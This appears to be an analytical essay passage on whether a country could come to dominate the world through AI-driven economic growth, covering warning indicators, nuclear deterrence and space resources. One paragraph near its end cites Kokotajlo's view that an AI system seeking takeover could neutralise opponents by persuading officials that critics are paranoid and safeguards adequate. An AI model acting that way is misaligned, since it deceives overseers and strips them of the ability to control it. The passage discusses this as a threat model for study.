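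Growth has already slowed a great deal. Anthropic's revenue rose by more than 140 percent in the second quarter but only about 47 percent in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At 47 percent a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed about the same in October and November, nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026). The company's revenue target for 2028 is $190 to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), whereas tenfold annual growth would give it a run rate of $8.1 trillion by October of that year.

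Revenue also overstates these companies' share of the economy, because much of it pays for inputs they buy from others. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power in the third quarter, so computing took about 59 cents of each dollar of revenue. If Anthropic bought or rented all its computing power from other companies, its value added was at most 41 cents per dollar of revenue, or about $33 billion a year at October's rate. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Its value added was therefore negative unless its payroll and the depreciation of its own equipment exceeded $10.9 billion. Value added would be higher if statisticians counted model training as investment.

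This correction alone does not invalidate the extrapolation, because at tenfold annual growth Anthropic would go from $33 billion to $81 billion in less than five months.

The extrapolation is impossible because customers have to pay for AI out of their own incomes. If workers receive half of world output, or $64 trillion a year, a monopolist whose AI replaced all of them for slightly less than their wages would take in at most about that much. Anthropic's revenue would reach that limit in under three years at tenfold growth, and could then grow only as fast as the economy. Competition would keep revenue far below the limit. The Straits Times article attributes OpenAI's third-quarter recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, and a company that has to cut prices to win customers does not have the monopoly that Davidson's scenario requires.

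So far, AI companies have grown mainly by taking a larger share of what customers already spend. That could continue for some time, since even $1 trillion a year in revenue would be less than 1 percent of world output. But once customers were spending as much on AI as they could afford, a company's revenue could grow quickly only if the economy did. That would again depend on how fast machines could multiply and who owned them.

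## How much warning would the rest of the world have?

The faster machines multiply, the less time everyone else has to respond. Suppose a leader starts with 25 percent of world output while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent a year. If the leader's output doubles every year, it passes half of world output after about 1.7 years and 90 percent after about five years. If its output doubles every month, it passes half in under two months and 90 percent in about five months.

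| Leader's output doubles every | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Leader's share when the first GDP figure appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 26% |
| 2 years | 3.5 years | 10 years | 27% |
| 1 year | 1.7 years | 5 years | 29% |
| 6 months | 10 months | 2.4 years | 34% |
| 3 months | 5 months | 14 months | 45% |
| 1 month | 7 weeks | 5 months | 84% |

The last column allows for the delay in official statistics. The United States publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, so if growth took off on 1 January, the first figure to show it would appear at the end of April. By then, a country whose output doubled every year would have raised its share of world output by only four percentage points. If its output doubled every month, the contest would be practically over before the figure was published.

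The table assumes that the leader jumps from ordinary growth to its new pace overnight. A gradual run-up gives others much more time. Suppose the leader grows by 6 percent in the first year, 12 in the second, 24 in the third and 48 in the fourth (all continuously compounded), and then doubles its output every year. It passes half of world output after 4.5 years instead of 1.7, and 90 percent after almost eight years instead of five. At the end of the second year, two and a half years before it passes half, its share is still only 27 percent. But its national accounts would already show that something had changed, because no country at the technological frontier has grown by 12 percent a year since the Second World War.

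Growth might also keep accelerating after the first yearly doubling, which would shorten the warning further. If the leader's growth rate doubled with every three doublings of output, in line with Davidson and Hadshar's inference for robots, the leader would pass half of world output after about 16 months and 90 percent after just under three years.

### Would output double in four years before it doubled in one?

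In a forecast quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Paul Christiano expected "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He called this a "slow takeoff", though Bostrom had used that phrase for a change lasting decades or centuries. A four-year doubling means growth of 19 percent a year, about six times the present rate.

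Even if Christiano is right, others might get little warning of a single country pulling away, because his forecast is about world output. If only the leader accelerated, its output would have to rise 4.6-fold in four years for world output to double, and by then it would already produce 58 percent of the total.

The leader's own GDP would give an earlier signal. If it doubled in four years and then again in one, the leader's share of world output would rise from 25 to 37 percent and then to 53 percent. Kokotajlo agreed, in a discussion of his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably speed up in a few countries first.

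Christiano has also become less sure of his forecast, lowering its probability from 70 percent to between 50 and 60 percent in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The post argues that AI could improve gradually for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect GDP, and then take over most of it quite suddenly. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output.

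Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 100 to 300, which takes the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before that, AI output grew from about 1 to 100, so the total grew from about 101 to 200. That is almost a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would complete it. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from 12.5 to 125, and the total rises by only an eighth in the four years before. The table shows how much AI adds to growth in each case.

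| | AI output triples every year | AI output grows tenfold every year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three years before the doubling year | 7% | 0.1% |
| Two years before | 20% | 1% |
| One year before | 50% | 11% |
| The doubling year | 100% | 100% |

If AI output triples each year, there would be about three years of unmistakable warning in GDP, compared with one year if output grows tenfold annually. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown about tenfold a year, and even in the slower third quarter of 2026 it grew at a pace of more than fourfold a year. But revenue is a poor measure of AI output because some of it only replaces what customers used to spend on other software.

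Christiano himself thinks the model exaggerates the speed, because AI and people make each other more productive, which raises output early on, and because the supply of chips and machines grows more slowly than the supply of AI labour. But companies might use most of their AI for AI research. AI progress could then accelerate once AI output equalled the work of millions of people, long before it equalled that of billions.

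He suggested watching AI revenue. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the economy, the four-year doubling would very likely come first. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether the doubling came first would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in about $131 billion a year, which is still in the uncertain range.

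### Why an industrial build-up is hard to hide

A leader would have to build an enormous number of factories, mines and power stations to triple its output relative to everyone else's, and satellites can photograph all of these. The leader would also probably order turbines, transformers and machine tools from foreign companies, whose order books would fill up a year or more before the new plants produced anything.

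Davidson and Hadshar give reasons to expect the build-up to lag behind the software. In the Forethought note, they estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and robot technology doubles every one to four years. Companies now need one or two years to build a factory, and Davidson and Hadshar point out that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. If that is impossible at first, other governments would have a year or more between the arrival of AI that can do all cognitive work and a decisive change in the leader's output.

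80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two camps in the same disagreement. People with economics backgrounds tend to expect AI, technology and industry to accelerate together over 5 to 20 years, driven by chips and robots. People from mathematics, physics and computer science more often expect AI to improve its own software explosively within 3 to 12 months, with industry following. If the first camp is right, other countries would have several budgets and probably several elections in which to respond.

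Some of the build-up would not be visible. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that their factories, if converted, could make 100 million to a billion human-sized robots a year. American car plants made a similar switch to aircraft in the Second World War. A converted plant would look much the same from above, and its owner could plausibly describe the first robots as an ordinary product. Observers would also have to work out what a new power station was for, and a data centre that runs AI researchers looks like one that serves chatbot customers.

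### Why GDP might move too late

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people who wait for GDP to accelerate may wait past the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both that loss and faster growth, but he sees no reason for them to happen at the same time.

One reason the rest of the world might have little warning is that new AI abilities appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day could advise a political faction, but it would have to become cheaper than human workers before it could transform the economy. Companies would then need years to design products, test them and build factories. In the meantime, a government might keep its best AI to itself. In one scenario, the economy takes so long to adopt each new technology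 that growth jumps from 3 to 300 percent a year without passing through 30.

His historical example is the European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. World output was still growing roughly as it had since antiquity, and its growth picked up strongly only around 1850. So someone watching only world output would have noticed European dominance about 150 years late.

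This example supports Kokotajlo's argument less well for growth than for conquest. The empires took territory with ships and guns, which does not require a larger economy, whereas a country can't outgrow the world without its output rising. The argument still matters because other countries could lose the ability to prevent the outcome before the leader's GDP rose. By then, the leader might already have the designs, robots and stockpiles it needed.

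Of all this, GDP would miss research the most. When a company uses AI for its own research, national statisticians value the work at what it costs. According to 80,000 Hours, a chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and the world has about 10 million scientists. If a chip could do one scientist's work, a company could run 10 million AI scientists day and night for about $175 billion a year, or half a percent of American GDP. Human knowledge workers at only $20 an hour would cost ten times as much for the same hours. A company could therefore match the world's scientific workforce while the statistics showed only slightly higher spending on research. 80,000 Hours thinks a single company could end up with 10 or even 100 times the brainpower of the world's scientists while the world otherwise looked much as it does today.

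Even the part that GDP captures might change late. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, in World Commerce Review, describes a growth model in which automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the growth rate and automating 13 percent makes growth explosive. If AI took over another 2 percent of tasks each year, growth would go from doubled, which might look like a good boom, to explosive in two and a half years. According to the article, the 13 percent figure is so low because the model leaves out bottlenecks. But adding bottlenecks doesn't necessarily lengthen the warning. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, the explosion comes later, but growth looks ordinary for most of the time before it.

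If the software and industrial phases overlap, as Kokotajlo believes, the rest of the world would lose much of the year or more of warning that Davidson and Hadshar's sequence seems to provide. In the Forethought discussion, he imagined that Israel had superintelligent AI six months before the United States. While American companies were still converting factories to build their first robots, Israel would already be making advanced robots and weapons in large numbers. If progress ran 100 times faster than normal, he argued, those six months would equal 50 years of ordinary military progress. Davidson doubts that machines could multiply that quickly so soon. He finds it more plausible if superintelligence arrives later, because robots would have had longer to improve. Others would then see better robots coming but have less time after the software took off.

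### What to watch, in the order it would probably move

If AI research automates first and factories follow, the signs should appear in roughly the order below.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Self-reported? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of AI research | AI makes researchers perhaps 3 to 30% more productive (80,000 Hours, about 2025) | Mostly, by AI companies |
| Computing power | The United States has about 74% of recorded AI computing capacity (May 2025) | Partly |
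| Investment | Five American firms: $381 billion in 2025, about $755 billion forecast for 2026 (Wachter and Wachter) | Yes, in company filings and forecasts |
| Electricity use | Data centres use a low single-digit percentage of the world's electricity | Partly; much of it is estimated |
| Robot production | The world's stock of robots last took six years to double (Forethought) | Mostly, by manufacturers |
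| Trade shares | The United States sells roughly a tenth of world exports | No, official statistics |
| GDP | American output grew at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026 (Zacks, an investment research firm) | No, official statistics |

The share of AI research done by AI is the earliest indicator and the least reliable. Only AI companies know what that share is, and they decide what counts toward it. They also have reasons to exaggerate it when raising money and to understate it when they fear regulation. The 3 to 30 percent range dates from around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so it is probably too low by now. The most important question is whether AI research still slows down without people to direct it, and outsiders could only find that out with access to the company.

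The figure for computing power covers only a small part of the world's AI clusters, so its rate of change may be more informative than its level. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading companies' computing power grows three- to fourfold a year, while the number of AI chips produced roughly doubles. The leading companies are therefore taking a growing share of the world's supply, which would be an early step towards the monopoly a single company needs to dominate through growth.

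Investment figures are much firmer for past years, because companies file audited accounts. The 2026 figure combines four companies' forecasts with analysts' estimates for Microsoft. For 2027 the Wachters estimate about $1.09 trillion, or 19 percent of all private fixed investment in the United States, compared with 4 percent in 2024. No company has formally announced its 2027 total. The figures include Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries, and they leave out xAI and four specialised data-centre companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025. So far the money has gone mainly into chips and data centres. A shift into robot factories, mines and machine tools would be a much stronger sign that an industrial explosion had begun.

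Electricity use would show whether the computers were running, and later whether the factories were. In Binder's model, an automating economy doubles its electricity generation in four years and then again in two. But official American statistics group data centres with shops and offices, so it takes some work to tell what is causing a rise in demand.

Growth in the number of robots should be the clearest industrial signal. Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock to double in about a year once robots can build robots, so it would be alarming if the doubling time fell from six years to three and then to two. China installs about half of all new industrial robots, so the country to watch for this signal may not be the one with the best AI.

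Trade could change before GDP does, and imports would probably be more revealing than exports. If a small country tried to build a robot economy by buying what it needed abroad, as in Kokotajlo's Israeli example, its sudden purchase of a large part of the world's copper or machine tools would stand out in customs records. Its sales of AI services would not, because a factory in Germany can use an AI system in Texas without any goods crossing a border.

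GDP is the last warning sign to appear, and at present it shows nothing unusual. Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to American GDP in 2025 and expects about the same in 2026. That is mostly the cost of building data centres, so it largely duplicates the investment figures.

Economists have looked for better warning signs. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, devised several tests of whether computing was about to make growth accelerate sharply, and concluded that such an acceleration was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* builds on his tests and adds, among other series, real interest rates on safe assets. If people expected to become much richer soon, they would save less today, and borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

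Interest rates are a useful warning sign because they respond to expectations rather than production. 80,000 Hours reads financial markets as predicting no acceleration. But in the Wachters' model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point even though long-run growth averages about 7 percent a year. The rise is small because the future is so uncertain that people still want safe assets. Half a point is well within the range of ordinary movements, so low interest rates don't rule out a large acceleration.

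### What could others do with the time?

Other countries' economic options lose value as the leader grows. If the leader has a quarter of world output, the rest of the world can outgrow it only by trading as one bloc, and once the leader passes half, that bloc would be the smaller side. If the leader's output doubles every year, other countries have 1.7 years to form the bloc. The European Union and the South American bloc Mercosur opened trade talks in 1999 and announced a final agreement in 2024. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but they would have to agree on a common policy towards the leader as well as on tariffs. A bloc without good AI of its own would also gain little from its size.

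They could withhold inputs much sooner. The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a machine by refusing an export licence. A refusal hurts the leader most while it still needs new chips to grow and has not yet built a substitute for the machine, but it doesn't affect the chips the leader already has. An open threat might backfire, because a leader that saw a ban coming would stockpile machines and start work on replacements. Suppliers' ability to use the threat to bargain for a share of the gains depends on how long each side can wait.

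A country can tax what the leader's companies produce within its borders without any international agreement, but if it acts alone it risks losing the factories to a neighbour. Acting together is slow. For example, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax in 2021, but the first of them did not apply it until 2024.

It is also unclear what the money would buy. In the Forethought discussion, Davidson argued that governments with enough tax revenue could buy AI and new physical technology to keep up. Kokotajlo replied that the leading company would refuse any sale that might help a rival catch up. Taxes collected early, when several companies still compete to sell advanced AI, would therefore buy much more than taxes collected later.

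Buying stakes works best before anyone believes in the danger. At Anthropic's valuation of about $2 trillion, a tenth of the company costs $200 billion, or about 4 percent of Germany's annual output. If growth took off, a German fund that held the shares would receive part of the income even though the output counted as American. The Wachters infer from current share prices that investors see about a 4 percent chance per year of another large jump in AI productivity after 2030. If investors became certain of that jump, share prices would rise sharply to include most of the expected gains, so a fund that waited for proof would have to pay for those gains when it bought the shares.

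A stake in Anthropic would bring no control, because the founders hold a majority of the votes, and the leader's government could tax or seize the dividends. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, so any country that the leader came to see as an enemy would face a real risk.

### Why they might not act in time

Early evidence that a leader was outgrowing the world would be ambiguous. The American share of world output rose from about 21 percent in 2011 to about 26 percent in 2024, helped by a strong dollar, and nobody concluded that the country was about to outgrow the world. A leader whose output doubled yearly would gain nearly as much share in its first four months. Statisticians would spend part of that time checking the figures for errors, and investors would reasonably ask whether a surge in construction was a bubble.

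Followers' output would also be growing, partly because they could buy the leader's cheap products. Any response would make them poorer immediately in exchange for preventing a loss of relative position some years later, and each country would prefer that others bear that cost. If only one government banned the leader's AI, it would mainly handicap its own industry.

Kokotajlo describes a more deliberate obstacle. An AI system or company that wants to take over, he notes, needs only to neutralise the people who might oppose it, for example by persuading officials that the critics are paranoid and existing safeguards are enough. A country or company that is pulling ahead through growth could do the same with less deceit, by truthfully pointing out that it had attacked nobody and broken no treaty.

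Governments would also have to decide at human speed. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a reader suggested that technology might speed up abruptly while the social processes that adapt to it lagged behind. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive lead more likely than in earlier accelerations. Better AI could help officials analyse the situation, but it would not shorten the time parliaments need to pass a law or allies need to build trust.

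Some people are already trying to prepare before there is a clear signal. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. A month earlier the lab had launched dashboards on AI and the economy, warning that "We cannot afford to rely on anecdotes or lagging indicators" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Governments could go further and agree in advance how to respond to particular readings, for example by halting machine exports if any country's robot stock doubled within a year. They would then avoid spending months arguing about whether the danger was real.

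Chip export controls suggest how long a response takes without such an agreement. After first restricting chip sales to China, the United States took four years to add a rule against renting the same chips abroad. In that time, a leader whose output doubled annually would go from 25 to 83 percent of world output.

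## Would most of world output amount to dominance, and would it last?

If nobody responds in time and one country comes to produce 90 percent of world output, it could outspend all the others combined, and most of them would depend on it for their best machines, medicines and AI. It might still be unable to tell them what to do. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection to Davidson's essay. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either of them, because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

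### What nuclear weapons change

The political scientist James Fearon makes a fuller version of this argument in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety from invasion depended on the size and quality of its armed forces, which in turn depended on its population and economy. Nuclear weapons let a government destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion.

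He compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much poorer. If the United States tried to depose Kim Jong Un, he would have far more at stake than the American president, even if the American economy were ten times larger.

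But a threat of nuclear war is believable only over something a government would risk destruction to keep. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy gives a state's territory and the survival of its regime as examples. Nobody would believe such a threat over a lost export market or the sale of a copper mine. A leader that dominates through growth would take many small steps of this kind, so nuclear weapons are a poor defence against being outgrown. Russia, for example, could keep its independence while its share of world output fell to a tenth of one percent.

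Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil would need a nuclear-armed protector or weapons of their own, and the protector might be the country outgrowing them. As long as nuclear retaliation remains possible, Winter-Levy's objection therefore rules out complete world domination, which Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" requires, but not a leader that sets the terms of trade and technology for most of the world.

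### Could the leader prevent retaliation?

Davidson agreed that his essay should have addressed this. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a large technological lead, which would probably let it remove its rivals' ability to retaliate at some point. He called this step more speculative because it involves technology near its physical limits, such as tiny machines that double in number every month.

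A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the Foreign Affairs article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" and the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examine how AI might threaten this capability and describe three ways to stop a rival from retaliating.

| Method | How AI might help | How the rival could respond |
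| --- | --- | --- |
| Destroy all its weapons at once | Combine sonar, satellite and magnetic data to find submarines and missile trucks | Build decoys, cover roads with netting, jam sensors |
| Cut its leaders off from its weapons | Hack command networks | Keep backup networks, or give standing orders: British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister to open if Britain is destroyed |
| Shoot down its missiles | Predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys | Launch more decoys, use missiles that change course, or smuggle bombs in |

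Any of these would have to work almost perfectly on the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. Suppose a rival launches 300 warheads and the leader's defences have an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average three would get through, and the chance of stopping all 300 is only about 5 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping them all, the defences could let through no more than about one warhead in 30,000 on average. The first method leaves as little room for error, because by Winter-Levy's figures a single surviving submarine could carry up to 200 warheads.

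Economic size would help most with missile defence, where the defender has to pay for interceptors while the attacker adds cheap decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Suppose stopping a decoy costs 50 times as much as building one, and the United States and Russia spend the same share of their output on interceptors and decoys respectively. The United States, with 15 times Russia's output, would lose today. If it produced 90 percent of world output and Russia kept its present share of the rest, it would have about 400 times Russia's output and would win. Russia could still deliver bombs in other ways, and is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans.

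Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike. His main exception is AI that can control people's minds, if one side gets it first. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried that a large lead in AI could make such a strike possible, and notes that the strike could start and end a war between great powers within hours.

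Strategists also disagree about how close to perfect a strike would have to be. Many academics think a country expecting even a few warheads in return would never attack. American policymakers have long assumed that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If the policymakers are right, AI that could destroy 295 of a rival's 300 missiles would give the leader real power over that rival, even though the rival could still retaliate with the other five.

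The outcome depends on whether the leader's technology improves faster than its rivals can adapt. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter, but the navy never came close to being able to destroy all of them at once. Winter-Levy notes that a rival might not notice better analysis of existing intelligence, but it would notice oceans filled with sensors or a vast missile shield. An advantage from industrial growth would mostly be visible. Rivals could respond with decoys and netting, which don't require advanced AI, unless the leader's industry doubled so quickly that they had only months to do so.

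Some responses would make an accidental war more likely, such as letting junior officers launch missiles if their leaders are cut off. Nuclear-armed states broadly accept that a person should stay in control of any launch, but according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, they have not held sustained talks on how to put this into practice.

### Would twice a rival's output be enough?

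In Forethought's January 2026 podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss a threshold for dominance far below 90 percent of world output. They suggest that producing twice as much as a rival could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

A rich economy now takes about thirty years to double, so the thirty-year figure would follow if a country with twice the output were one doubling further along the same path. But by that reasoning, the United States, with 15 times Russia's output, would be nearly four doublings, or almost 120 years, ahead of Russia, and about 300 years ahead of North Korea. Much of the difference in output between countries comes from population and the number of machines, which are weak evidence of whose weapons are better.

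In an industrial explosion, a lead in output might imply even less of a lead in technology. In Binder's model, an automated economy doubles about once a year by building more of the same machines. A country with twice its rival's output would then be about a year ahead, with no better technology. The 30-year figure is more plausible if most growth comes from new inventions that the leader keeps secret, because a doubling of output would then involve many more discoveries.

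Even a real 30-year lead might not overcome nuclear deterrence. In 2017, almost 60 years after the United States deployed its first intercontinental missiles, North Korea first tested a missile that could reach the American mainland, yet it still deters an invasion. A 30-year lead in every field, including ways to find and destroy nuclear weapons, would matter more than a lead in missiles alone. But nobody has ever had such a lead over a nuclear-armed state, so the claim that it would be enough is a guess.

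A leader able to disarm its rivals would also have to be willing to try. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union or stop it from building a bomb. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' fear that the public would not tolerate an unprovoked attack. The United States also failed to impose its will on Vietnam or the Taliban despite its military superiority. Those two cases would be less reassuring if robots fought the war and policed the defeated country, since the leader's voters would not see their own soldiers die.

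If Davidson's reply is right, rivals would have a strong reason to act before the leader could disarm them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's aggressive attempt to dominate AI, in a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than what AI can do. China might attack American data centres because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even if that fear was mistaken. Growth would then lose its main attraction as a route to dominance, which was that it was peaceful.

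### Could the winners be outgrown in turn?

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would also set a precedent for some of its members to break away and outgrow the rest. In Davidson's example, 51 of 100 equal economies outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the 51 break away. The splitting could continue with groups of 14, 8, 5 and 3 until only two were left.

But if the 26 left early, the 25 they left behind could trade with the 49 outsiders, and that group of 74 would outgrow the 26. The 26 would be the larger side only once the 49 outsiders combined produced less than one member of the bloc, which requires the bloc to have more than 98 percent of world output. Even with b = 1, when growth depends strongly on size, a bloc that starts at 51 percent has to multiply its output about 1,200-fold to reach that share. That is close to the thousandfold rise in energy use that Erdil and Besiroglu consider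 possible, so growth on Earth might end before the bloc could safely split. The 26 could leave sooner if they had better technology than the others.

Davidson offers four reasons why the precedent might not stop the first bloc from forming.

- **Risk-taking.** People stage coups even though this makes later coups against them more likely. But a coup offers its leaders enormous gains, whereas most members of a bloc of rich democracies would be risking a comfortable position. Fear is a better reason to take the risk: a country might join because it expects a rival bloc to form without it.
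- **Ideology.** A shared cause such as democracy could hold a bloc together for the five years or so that a leader with yearly doublings needs. It is much less reliable over several decades, in which member countries might stop being democracies or change their minds about who their enemies are.
- **Credible commitments.** If AI enforced a promise never to split, members would need a way to check that it would really do so, and nobody has one. The most advanced member would probably build the system, and the others would have the most to fear from that member.
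- **Government power.** A commenter on Davidson's essay asked where a government would get the power to hold its country together if a small elite owned nearly all the machines and the government no longer depended on the population for taxes or soldiers. It might then serve the elite, which could decide to leave most of its own citizens behind.

Davidson favours two replies, ideology and government power, but they apply to different cases. Government power can hold a country together, but no country yet produces a majority of world output. The United States and its allies together do so at market exchange rates, but they have no common government, so they would have to rely on ideology and on trust in the United States.

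### What happens when growth runs out?

Even a leader that keeps its economy united and deters its rivals could lose its advantage later. Once it reaches the limits of technology, energy and land, it stops growing and its followers catch up.

A large share of world output would then last only about as long as the lead in time that created it. If output doubles every year, a leader five years ahead of a follower with equal natural resources produces 97 percent of their combined output. Once the leader stops growing, the follower catches up in five years.

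In the long run, when everyone has the same technology, each country's output would depend mainly on the resources it controls. If the scarcest resource were sunlight falling on land, the United States would end up with about 7 percent of world output, its share of the world's land outside Antarctica. Russia would have about 12 percent. The American share would have risen for a few years while the United States outgrew the world, then fallen well below today's 25 percent.

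This assumes the leader doesn't use its lead to get more resources or to keep followers from catching up. It could buy foreign land and mines while it was rich, but foreign governments could tax or confiscate them. Kokotajlo argued in the discussion of Davidson's essay that the leader would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space, or the others would catch up.

No one knows when the plateau would come or how high it would be. Technology might keep improving for centuries, or the followers might never master the last and hardest inventions. Davidson adds that the leader could end up poorer by cutting itself off, if continued trade would have let the whole world reach a higher plateau.

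### Taking resources that nobody owns

Davidson's second route to dominance, the Grabbing New Resources Argument, could avoid the plateau. Less than one billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If a country could collect the rest with solar panels in space, and had enough raw materials to build them, its output could rise by a factor of about a billion. The Forethought essay also describes the high seas, which cover nearly half of the planet's surface, as unclaimed.

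Suppose the United States has 90 percent of world output because of a temporary technological lead. If every country takes space resources in proportion to its output, the United States gets 90 percent of the solar system's energy. Other countries can later copy its technology, but they can't catch up, because they have only a tenth of the resources between them. Space would thus make an existing lead permanent but wouldn't increase it, since a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the energy.

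Starting early might be enough for the leader to gain a larger share than its output alone would suggest. Suppose a country with 60 percent of world output starts building factories in space two years before anyone else, the number of factories doubles every three months, and everyone keeps the sunlight they reach first. The leader's factories double eight times in those two years, so if the others then start on a scale that matches their output, the leader has almost 400 times as many factories as they do and ends up with over 99 percent of the energy.

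A first mover might also physically shut others out, because solar collectors close to the sun block light from reaching those farther away. Davidson thinks such winner-takes-all dynamics are plausible but leaves open whether they exist. Factories might not be able to copy themselves in space without parts from Earth, or the necessary materials might be scarce.

Other countries would probably try to stop a leader that was about to take everything. They would have some time, because even if the leader's energy use doubled every three months, it would take about seven and a half years to go from using as much sunlight as Earth receives to using the sun's entire output. They could copy the technology, attack the leader's satellites or threaten its launch sites. A nuclear threat would be more believable from a country facing permanent irrelevance than from one losing an export market, because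 the first would have more at stake. Davidson suggests that the leader might calm such fears by credibly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, though they would have to trust that promise forever.

One commenter on the essay argued that nuclear weapons would hardly matter to a leader whose industry was mostly off the planet. That seems right for its factories, but deterrence works by threatening people, and most of the leader's citizens would still live on Earth long after its industry had moved to space.

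Taking the solar system would also break the international norms that growth was supposed to leave intact. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating outer space by claiming sovereignty, using it or occupying it. Since 2015, the United States has allowed its companies to own the materials they extract there, though lawyers disagree about whether the treaty permits this. The treaty has no rules for dividing the sun's energy among countries, and any party can withdraw with one year's notice.
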